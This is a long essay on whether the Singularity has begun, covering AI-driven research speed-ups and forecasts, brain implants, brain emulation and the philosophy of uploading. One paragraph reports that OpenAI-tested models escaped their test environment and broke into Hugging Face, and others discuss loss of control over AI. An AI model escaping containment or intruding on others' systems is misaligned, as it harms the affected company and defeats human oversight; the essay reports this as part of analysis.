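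That had not happened by September 2026. US productivity had not jumped, and unemployment was steady at 4.1%, according to Zhao (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, blamed the delay on the cost of reorganising companies and their data. He estimated that current models could eventually add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which would be a very large gain, but of a kind that economists know how to describe.

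The event-horizon sense fits the declarations worst, even though Clark took his title from it. If the Singularity had begun in that sense, nobody could predict what lies beyond this year, yet Clark showed finance officials a model of the economy in 2030. Altman also assumed in December that people can still make predictions, since he wanted governments to limit how far AI gets ahead of people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

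Forecasters have made mistakes. Nobody knew in advance how the Riemann proof would go, but the same is true of proofs by people. Vinge meant a much broader failure of foresight, in which experts would be unable even to say which questions matter.

People have lost control of AI systems in particular cases. Days before Altman's July podcast, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Clark knew of this and similar incidents, yet he told the IMF meeting that AI was still under human control, according to Cailian Press. He thought people had only a few years left to build safeguards. So in his view the Singularity has begun only in the sense of speed, because people have not yet lost control of AI overall.

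Altman's plea for limits makes sense only if governments can still enforce them. He said he was not very confident that "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, would go well for people. But people may lose control even without an intelligence explosion, and the economist Smith now doubts that debates about AI safety should focus on one (*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

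The claim that the Singularity has begun has the best evidence when "Singularity" means an intelligence explosion, because AI now helps to improve AI. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The feedback loop therefore exists, but one estimate of faster progress cannot show that the loop is strong enough to cause an explosion.

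### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the explosion is close but has not happened yet. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

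METR's report was their main reason. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace on a logarithmic scale, it has multiplied the pace by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. Three months earlier, even in the group's fastest forecast, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Using only the runs of their full model that matched the new figure, they got a central date of February 2027, but it moved later when the runs also had to match the slower pace of May.

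The agreement among the extrapolations is weaker evidence than it seems, because several use recent data from the same company and some rely on staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had made the date more than a year earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a date that moves this much is a poor basis for announcing that the event has begun.

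The best current dissent is *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* by Tadepalli (2026), who had largely accepted METR's findings. Tadepalli argues that faster AI research is evidence only that AI can automate AI research. To beat experts in every other field, AI may need data that companies can collect only slowly, and METR did not study that step. People who already expected progress to stall at that step have no reason to change their minds.

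Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because its researchers had more computing power for experiments. If AI therefore accounted for 40% of the speed-up rather than 80%, it would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.3. The writer Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that no explosion was imminent, but he wrote in September, before the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

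Many people expect far less change. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, about 80% of each group questioned thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much as it did in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to \$44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The institute's analysts point out that electricity and cars took decades to affect measured productivity. Such delays have much less effect on research inside an AI company. Williams distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. The events of 2026 leave little doubt about the direction, and most of the remaining dispute is about speed and scale.

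### What would show that the declarations were premature

The earliest test is in AI research. If leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the date, and those who said in 2026 that an intelligence explosion was under way will look even more mistaken. The same would be true if AI were still speeding up research by a factor of only about 1.7 after several new models, or if that factor fell once companies stopped giving researchers more computing power. A company could measure AI's effect by comparing teams that have the same chips but different amounts of help from AI.

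Clark's definition needs a test outside mathematics. If AI keeps proving theorems while new medicines, batteries and materials reach people no faster than before, he will have mistaken a revolution in mathematics for a change in science as a whole. Drug approvals would be a slow measure, so the number of successful early trials would give an answer sooner.

Anton Korinek, who led the work on the economic scenarios, told Brown that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing. The scenarios differ most clearly near 2030. US output of about \$36 trillion in January 2030 would match the substantial scenario and rule out the extreme one. But output would not be a fair test of every declaration that the Singularity has begun. Altman said in December that "GDP may go down" while life gets much better, because AI will make so many things cheap. Anyone who agrees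 with him should name another measure in advance, such as the price of medical care or the number of diseases doctors can cure.

If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the intelligence-explosion school will have been right about self-improvement. The event-horizon school's view of the limits of prediction will be harder to defend, because people will have predicted the change and its date.

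## What brain implants and brain emulation can do

AI could surpass human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, without bringing a merger any nearer, because that also requires either a working link between a brain and a computer or a computer model good enough to replace the brain. Engineers have built links that let paralysed people type and speak, and at least one patient uses his for hours a day. Nobody has yet built a complete working model of even a worm's nervous system.

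### How an interface turns brain activity into words

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode close to a neuron can pick up. Most patients in the current trials have a spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling movement. Their muscles no longer respond, but the motor cortex, where the brain prepares movements, usually still becomes active when they try to move. Surgeons therefore place the electrodes in or near the motor cortex.

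Engineers then have to learn what the signals mean. They show a target on the right of a screen, ask the patient to try to move towards it, and count the spikes at each electrode. One electrode might pick up 20 spikes a second while the patient rests, 35 during attempts to move right and 5 during attempts to move left. After some practice with targets in every direction, a program called a decoder can estimate where the patient wants the cursor to go. The simplest kind calculates the cursor's speed in each direction as a weighted sum,

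$$v = b + w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

where $r_i$ is the spike rate at electrode $i$, and $b$ and the weights $w_i$ are the values that best fit the practice attempts. The patient can see the cursor and correct its course, so the decoder doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful.

Speech decoders use signals from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. A neural network estimates which sounds the patient is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words. Each decoder needs training data from its own patient. *A new path for brain-to-speech tech*, from Duke University School of Medicine, describes this as a major barrier to wide use.

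Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. An electrode can make neurons fire by passing a current, but it excites many of them at once, including fibres that pass nearby, in a pattern the brain would probably never produce on its own. Engineers who wanted to write a thought would not know which pattern of activity to aim for, whereas those training a cursor decoder know the right answer because they chose the target. Too much current can also damage tissue or cause a seizure.

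Simple kinds of writing to the brain work. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites an experiment in which stimulation gave a patient a sense of touch from a robotic arm and improved his control of it. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* reports that a stroke patient used a single implant from the company CorTec both for stimulation to aid recovery and to control a computer.

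*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes a 2012 method for tagging some of the neurons involved in a mouse's memory and later making the mouse recall it by shining light on them. Other researchers have since erased memories in mice and created artificial ones. In the recall experiments, the mouse had formed the memory itself, so the researchers needed to find the right neurons but not to understand how the neurons stored it. They would need that understanding to give someone knowledge of a language or of law.

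### What patients can do

Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a US quarter and has 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, which a robot inserts into the brain. On 21 November 2026, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) put the number of users at about 26. Four days later, Neuralink reported more than 30 participants.

The first of them, Noland Arbaugh, had his operation on 28 January 2024. He had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and controlled a computer by tapping its screen with a stick in his mouth, according to Ashlee Vance's profile in LIFE magazine. Within weeks, most of the threads had pulled out of his brain and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink changed the decoding software to make better use of the remaining signals, and he later reached about 8 bits a second on the company's own pointing test.

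The Neuralink implant's speed is close to what people manage with a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that needs no surgery and found 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second, against roughly 5 to 6 for a mouse. Neuralink's test counts bits differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the headband and the implant is too large for the difference in counting to explain.

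Speech decoding has improved even more. In 2023 a team at Stanford University decoded a patient's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used his implant for 3,800 hours over two years, or about five hours a day. He used it without researchers present and held a full-time job.

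In November the same university's researchers reported a system that turns brain signals directly into a voice with a delay of 10 milliseconds, short enough for natural conversation. According to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), listeners understood 94% of the words after the team reanalysed its data, and a former singer with ALS sang a scale. Other experts said the team still had to test the improved version in real time and make the whole system implantable. The company Paradromics (2026) already has a fully implanted device, and its first user has talked to her grandchildren by phone.

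Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, can be placed without opening the skull. It is a mesh tube carrying electrodes, which a doctor threads through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Synchron's chief executive told Forlini that 15 people had received one. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) gives results for the first ten, one of whom has used the device for more than five years. In the year after surgery, no complication from the device caused death or a permanent increase in disability. But the electrodes record through the wall of the vessel, so they pick up less detail than electrodes in the brain, and the vessel's position limits which parts of the cortex they can reach.

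On 12 November Synchron stopped enrolling patients in the trial of its second-generation device because of a fault in the lead that connects the electrodes to the implanted electronics. The company said it had found no danger to patients. Although AI can make better use of a weak signal, it can't recover one that is lost in a faulty lead.

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that doctors should not yet regard any type of implant as generally safe. The studies have few patients, some patients appear in more than one study, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Known problems include wound complications, side effects of stimulation and changes in the implanted materials. Patients may also come to depend on a device that later stops working.

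No brain implant of this kind is on sale in the United States. On 25 November Neuralink announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind a company uses to seek approval for sale. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end. The trial will test whether the implant helps people with ALS use a computer, not whether it would help a healthy person keep up with AI.

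### Whether bandwidth is the obstacle

Musk wants implants partly because he thinks people exchange information with computers too slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, suggest that people themselves may be the slow part. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

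An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, since a reader who sees "the next let" can guess what follows. At five characters a word, the typist's rate is

$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits a second.}$$

Small differences in how hard the typist hits each key don't count, because they don't change the text.

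To find out whether fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder memorised the cube in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second, and spent only slightly longer turning it. If the hands were the main limit, memorising should have been much faster than turning.

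| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits a second is therefore a rough figure that depends on what researchers count. Speech carries about 39 bits a second if they count its sounds but about 13 if they count its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

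A book of 100,000 words contains about 600,000 bits, counting spaces. Conveying it at 10 bits a second would take almost 17 hours, a fair estimate for typing it without a break. Reading it at the rates in the table would take four to six hours. A link running at the million bits a second that Musk hopes for would deliver the book in 0.6 seconds. But if the reader can't understand it any faster, the book would sit unread in the implant, as it now does on a phone. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* concludes that brains would communicate through a neural interface at the same 10 bits a second.

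Jiang more carefully concludes that extra electrodes help a great deal at first, because they reduce errors and bypass damaged nerves. By Zheng and Meister's method, the Stanford patient's 62 words a minute come to only about 5 bits a second, so there is room for improvement before thought becomes the limit. Beyond that point, the user still has to form intentions and confirm them. A decoder with more electrodes may detect a word that someone considered and rejected, or an insult they decided not to say, and only the user can decide which of these count as speech.

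Advocates of faster links can point out that all these measurements involve eyes, hands or voices, so an unseen stream of thought might run faster. Jiang accepts that this is an open question but doubts that the stream is thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed.

Another answer is that a few bits are enough if the machine already has the context. Synchron has used a model from OpenAI to suggest whole replies for patients to choose from. Picking one of four suggestions takes two bits, however long the reply is. This helps people who can hardly move, but a healthy person can choose from the same list by tapping a screen, so for healthy people it is an argument for better AI, not for an implant. The AI also writes most of what the person says.

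The case that bandwidth matters is stronger for minds that are joined than for minds that only exchange messages. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, so the connection could carry up to about two billion bits a second. A person types at only about 10. If a computer had to work with the brain as closely as its two halves work together, even Musk's million bits a second might be 2,000 times too slow, and bandwidth would be an obstacle to merging. Even with enough bandwidth, engineers would have to know what to send, and the brain would have to learn to use it.

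Jiang doubts that an implant, even with unlimited bandwidth, could load a physical skill into someone. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and years of correcting her own mistakes. Someone with different hands who received a copy of her brain activity would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could load facts, which may depend less on the body.

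### Links without brain surgery

Healthy people are unlikely to accept brain surgery to control a cursor slightly faster, so merging large numbers of people with machines would probably require an easier procedure. Subsense, the company Kurzweil advises, wants users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic writes that the cap shown in September was a non-working mock-up. The company would have to get enough particles to the right places, tell their signals apart from outside the head, and show that particles left in the brain do no harm.

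Merge Labs, the company Altman has backed, launched in January 2026 with about \$250 million, some of it from OpenAI. It aims to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to carry information in and out with ultrasound. Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain, but the skull weakens and distorts it. Ultrasound alone also detects changes in blood flow better than individual spikes, and blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neural activity, so the molecules would have to make faster signals visible.

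| Ability | Furthest stage so far |
|---|---|
| Moving a cursor, typing or speaking through a computer | Patients at home |
| Feeling touch through a robotic arm | Patients in laboratories |
| Triggering a chosen memory | Mice |
| Seeing through Neuralink's implant | Implanted in a blind cat; Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a human trial as upcoming |
| Subsense's nanoparticles and cap | Laboratory work and some tests on mice |
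| Merge Labs' molecules and ultrasound | A research plan |
| Loading knowledge or adding layers to the neocortex | An idea |

Every human result in the table comes from a patient who regained something lost to illness or injury, and none shows improved thinking in a healthy person.

### Whole brain emulation in five steps

Whole brain emulation would bypass the problem of linking a brain to a computer by modelling the entire brain. It has five steps:

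1. Preserve the brain. Technicians pump in chemicals that fix its structure in place, then cool it.
2. Scan it. The usual method is to cut the tissue into slices a few hundred-thousandths of a millimetre thick and photograph them with an electron microscope.
3. Trace the wiring. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Model the parts. Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change as it learns.
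5. Run the model, with a real or simulated body to give it something to see and do.

There is good evidence that long-term memories can survive without continuous electrical activity in the brain. If they couldn't, preservation would be hopeless. *Structural brain preservation* points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and that the patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. Some avalanche survivors have recovered in the same way. Short-term memories are more likely to be lost.

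Researchers have completed the second and third steps for some small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | The whole nervous system (1986) |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain (2024) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 1/500 of the brain (2025) |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre (2024) |

A team led by Philip Shiu used the fly map to build a computer model of the fly's brain. Every neuron in the model followed the same simple rule, and only the wiring and the type of chemical signal differed. When the team activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding, so a wiring map can explain a good deal about a reflex. However, the model could not learn or reproduce an individual fly's habits.

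Researchers recorded tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then mapped the wiring in the same piece of tissue, so they can check a model built from the wiring against what the living cells did. No existing technology can do this for a whole human brain.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. People spent about 33 working years correcting the fly map, so the same effort per neuron would take about 20 million working years for a human brain, and human neurons are much larger. Better software will have to do nearly all of this work. Storage is also a problem, because images of the cubic millimetre of mouse brain took up about 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes), and a human brain is about 1.2 million times as large.

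### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had a map of the worm C. elegans's nervous system for forty years, but they still can't predict everything the worm will do. The original map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Neurons also differ in how readily they fire, and many release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. A model also needs the rules by which experience changes connections, because without them it couldn't form new memories.

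Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories and whether they could be read from a map of it. The survey drew 312 responses in late 2024, 33 from specialists in memory storage and the rest from people who had presented work at a neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly. Fewer, 46%, agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static map of a brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed to read a memory, 47% chose recordings of the brain's changing activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

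The median estimate was a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents seem to have chosen a figure near the median. The median estimate of the chance that someone could create a successful emulation from a preserved brain was also about 40%.

These numbers need some caution because only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others replied, and people who found the subject absurd may have ignored the invitation. Emil Kendziorra, one of the three researchers, also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation. A separate survey, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, found more doubt among doctors. In that survey, 28% thought preservation might plausibly allow some form of revival, and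 47% thought it implausible. Revival is harder than decoding one memory, and it also raises the question of whether the revived person would be the same one.

### How long and how much

The neuroscientists' median dates for a successful emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is also 2045. The neuroscientists answered before AI did so much research by itself, so a similar survey now might give earlier dates.

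Cost also indicates how far off a map of the human brain is. The American government programme that produced the mouse map had a budget of about \$100 million, and the map contains roughly 84,000 neurons, so each cost about \$1,200. At that price, a human map would cost about \$100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. This estimate is too high, because the programme's budget also paid for recordings and for developing the methods. To map a human brain for \$10 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about 12 cents, a ten-thousandth of what it was. If the cost halved every two years, that would take about 27 years.

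Running the model might be the cheapest part of emulating a brain. By Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power, the hardware to run it would have cost between \$1,000 and \$100,000 in 2023. Those estimates apply only if a fairly simple description of each neuron is enough. If memories depend on the state of individual molecules, the scan would have to be far more detailed and the computer far more powerful.

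AI should help most with tracing neurons, which requires recognising shapes in images, and with fitting models to recordings. It can help less with the measurements themselves, and researchers still have to find out how living neurons change as an animal learns. The worm is the obvious animal for testing whether a model gets these changes right, because it has only 302 neurons.

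## Whether a person would survive merging or uploading

Suppose engineers could build a complete working emulation of a human brain, which they are nowhere near doing. The person whose brain they scanned would still want to know whether they would wake up in the computer or simply die. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), tried to reassure them by describing an imaginary operation:

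1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain.
2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and record the signals there. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a nearby computer, giving it the same inputs as the living tissue.
3. The surgeon and the patient compare the program's signals with the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they nearly match.
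4. The patient presses a button that lets the program's signals override the tissue's. Pressing and releasing it should make no difference that the patient can notice.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the unneeded cells and starts on the next layer.

When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand and the abandoned body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens the eyes of a new artificial body.

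While the patient holds the button down, the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue would have sent. The patient would therefore say that nothing had changed, even if part of their experience had gone. The test can show that the program works as a replacement part, but not what it is now like to be the patient.

In an earlier essay, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), Moravec called his view of the person "pattern identity". On this view, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". Kurzweil holds much the same view. Moravec contrasted it with "body identity", the view that a person lasts only as long as the material of the body does. One argument for the pattern view is that the body replaces its atoms over a lifetime, yet we remain the same people. This shows that we don't need any particular atoms, but not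 that silicon would do as well, because living cells replace their molecules with others of the same kind.

Uploading could fail in two ways. The computer might act like the patient without having any experiences, or it might be conscious but be someone else with the patient's memories. The philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, treat these as separate problems, because proof that uploads are conscious would not prove that anyone had survived uploading.

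### The fading qualia argument

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used them to argue that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. His argument begins by assuming the opposite:

1. Assume that silicon cannot be conscious. A robot could then have chips organised exactly like Chalmers's neurons, and behave exactly as he does, without experiencing anything.
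2. Imagine a series of cases between Chalmers and the robot. In each one, a chip replaces one more neuron and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so behaviour never changes.
3. The first case in the series is conscious and the last is not. Somewhere in between, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron switches off a whole field of vivid experience, and putting the neuron back restores it. No known law of nature works like that.
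5. If it fades, consider someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. Joe is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences.
6. Both results are very hard to believe, so the assumption in step 1 is probably false.

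The conclusion fits functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever material it runs on. Chalmers makes the slightly weaker claim that, under the laws of nature, any two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences. He says his argument makes this plausible but does not prove it.

Chalmers has a separate argument against the possibility that the robot is conscious but sees blue where he sees red. If it did, somewhere in the series two cases would differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but involve noticeably different experiences. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Each time someone flipped the switch, the apple on his desk would look a different colour to him but he would not notice, which Chalmers finds even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

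An upload would probably be a program on an ordinary computer, which resembles a brain less than a network of separate chips does. Chalmers extends the argument to programs by imagining each neuron replaced with a tiny clerk. The clerks then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one clerk does all the work. If experience never fades along the way, the whole system of clerk and records is conscious, though its experiences are not the clerk's. Many people find this absurd, but Chalmers replies that a mass of neurons is an equally surprising place to find a mind.

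### The biological objection

The philosopher John Searle thought that organisation alone could not produce a mind. He pointed out that water pipes could have the same organisation as a brain, and he did not believe they would be conscious. He also imagined a patient whose surgeon is gradually replacing brain tissue with silicon. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that everything is going dark, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

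Searle's patient, unlike Joe, knows that something is wrong. Chalmers answers that a belief such as "I am going blind" would have to be independent of everything happening in the patient's head. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported ordinary thoughts about the object, and Searle does not think the chips can support new thoughts. This is a good reply to Searle's story, but it does not refute the biological view itself, because Joe may be wrong about his experiences.

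Some critics think Joe is less strange than Chalmers makes him out to be. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's brain works as well as anyone's. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If Joe's reports about his own experience are all false, something in him is failing, even if every part gives the right outputs.

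A chip may also be unable to do everything a neuron does. Neurons respond to heat, chemicals and blood flow as well as to one another's signals, and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have questioned whether anything but living tissue could have the same detailed organisation. Chalmers accepts that his argument covers only perfect functional copies. It is therefore of limited use to a patient, because any emulation that engineers could sell would be an approximation.

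Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, grants that the chips work perfectly but still resists the argument. He compares the series of replacements to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one speck at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across a living brain, then halfway through the series it may be indefinite whether Joe has that vivid experience or none at all. He never definitely has a dim one, so no conscious person is ever badly mistaken about their own experience.

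Mogensen's reply requires consciousness to have vague boundaries, which many philosophers deny. If the surgeon starts with the neurons that handle vision, most people who think silicon can't be conscious would expect the patient to lose visual experience and keep the rest. Mogensen has to deny this, since it would bring back the problem of a conscious person who doesn't notice being blind. He argues that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of the whole, which has the odd consequence that the patient's visual and auditory experiences would continue or end together.

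He shows that someone can consistently hold that silicon minds are impossible, though he does not claim to have shown that they are. On that view, Moravec's patient could go into the operation conscious, report throughout that all was well, and end up experiencing nothing.

### Two people cannot both be one

Even if the upload is conscious, the person who was scanned may not survive as the upload. Schneider and Mandik discuss an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour and pays for a scan that copies his mind into an android without harming his brain. The copy is perfect, but Jake wakes up on the operating table, still in his own body and still ill.

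"Identical" can mean exactly alike, as two new phones are, or it can mean one and the same thing. A person who hopes to survive needs the second kind of identity. Let $J$ be Jake before the scan, $B$ the man on the table and $C$ the android's mind. If both were Jake, then

$$B = J \text{ and } C = J, \text{ so } B = C.$$

But $B$ and $C$ are in different places, and only one of them has a tumour, so they are two people, and at most one can be Jake. The man on the table has Jake's body and brain and an unbroken history, so he has the better claim to being Jake.

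Suppose that the scan had destroyed Jake's brain. The android's mind would be the same as it was when his brain survived. If the android was not Jake while the man on the table was alive, it is hard to see how killing that man could turn it into Jake. A defender of uploading can say that a person continues as whichever later being has the best claim to be that person, so the android becomes Jake when it has no rival. But then whether Jake survives depends on what happens to somebody else's body in another room.

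Moravec was willing to say that both are Jake. He compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message no matter how many books contain it. On his account, two copies are one person at first and become two as their experiences diverge, so destroying one copy immediately kills nobody, but destroying it after a year is murder. The philosopher Pete Mandik similarly suggests that a mind may be abstract, like the story of a novel, which remains one story even if the novel is printed a thousand times.

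Susan Schneider objects to the view that the mind is a program. A program, considered as a list of instructions, is abstract, so it has no location, never changes and causes nothing. A mind, however, has one thought after another and makes a hand move. It could therefore at most be a particular run of a program, and two computers running the same program produce two separate runs. Her objection seems right about what a patient cares about, since a man with a tumour will still have it and feel it after a perfect scan.

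Moravec called such fear a holdover from our "one-copy past". But even on his view, the man on the table has some reason to be afraid. He has been awake since the scan, so he and the android have begun to diverge, and nobody else has the thoughts he has had since then.

### Survival without identity

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people like Jake worry about the wrong relation. Patients have survived the removal of half their brain to treat severe epilepsy. Suppose surgeons could move half of your brain into another body, that it carried your memories and character, and that the other half died. Most people would say that you had survived. Now suppose surgeons successfully transplanted both halves, each into a different body. You can't be identical to both of the resulting people, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be you.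 It seems to follow that you no longer exist.

Yet each of the two has everything the single survivor had in the first case. Parfit thought it absurd to regard a double success as equivalent to death. He concluded that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity is the overlapping chain of memory, character and intention that normally joins someone to their future self. Both survivors can be continuous with the original person in this way, even though they cannot both be identical to that person.

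If Parfit is right, the copying objection is much weaker, because it proves that the android is not Jake but does not prove that this is as bad for Jake as dying. Parfit considered a similar case, in which a machine sends a replica of a man to Mars and leaves the original with only days to live. He thought the man's prospect was about as good as ordinary survival.

However, a critic can point out that when surgeons divide a brain, each new person keeps half of the original tissue, which may never have stopped working, whereas the android keeps none of it. Someone could therefore agree that identity is not what matters, but still refuse to be uploaded because they think what matters is that the brain keeps working.

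### Replacing 1% a month

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers gives a separate argument that a person could survive gradual uploading. He imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a person's brain with an equivalent circuit each month, so that after 100 months no biological brain is left. The person very plausibly survives each step, because people survive much greater damage to their brains. If each step preserves the person, then the person at the end is the same as the one at the start.

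Chalmers then shortens the intervals from months to minutes to seconds. It would be odd if the speed of an upload decided whether the person survived, so they might survive even a quick one.

The weak point is that many tiny steps can add up to a large change. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing enough grains eventually leaves only one. Chalmers could answer this objection to his fading qualia argument because he had an independent reason to reject the middle cases, since they would contain people like Joe, who is mistaken about his own experiences. That reason doesn't apply to identity, because if identity can be lost gradually, someone whose brain is half silicon may be only partly the original person without anyone being mistaken about their experiences.

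Someone who doubts that a person would survive quick uploading can also reverse the argument. If a one-second replacement would kill the patient, and speed makes no difference, then an eight-year replacement would too. A surgeon who kept the removed tissue and reassembled it would also have a second candidate for being the patient, made of the original brain. This problem doesn't arise in Moravec's operation, because suction draws the cells away.

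### Schneider's warning and ordinary growth

Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, that sells a package called Merge. Over five years, Merge enhances a customer's mental abilities and transfers all of them to the cloud. They point out that whether the customer survives depends on what a person is.

| Theory | What has to continue | The customer after five years |
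|---|---|---|
| Brain-based | The living brain | Dead |
| Soul | An immaterial soul | Alive if the soul stays with the new system, which nobody knows how to check |
| Psychological | Memories, beliefs and character | Alive, if the changes are not too great |
| No self | Nothing, because there was never a lasting self | A question with no survivor in it |

Schneider told Nautilus that uploading would be "suicide", because the upload would not be conscious and would not be the person. With Turner, she argues more cautiously that philosophers disagree too much for anyone to be confident, and calls this attitude metaphysical humility. The cautious position is easier to defend, because the arguments so far rule out neither a conscious upload nor survival.

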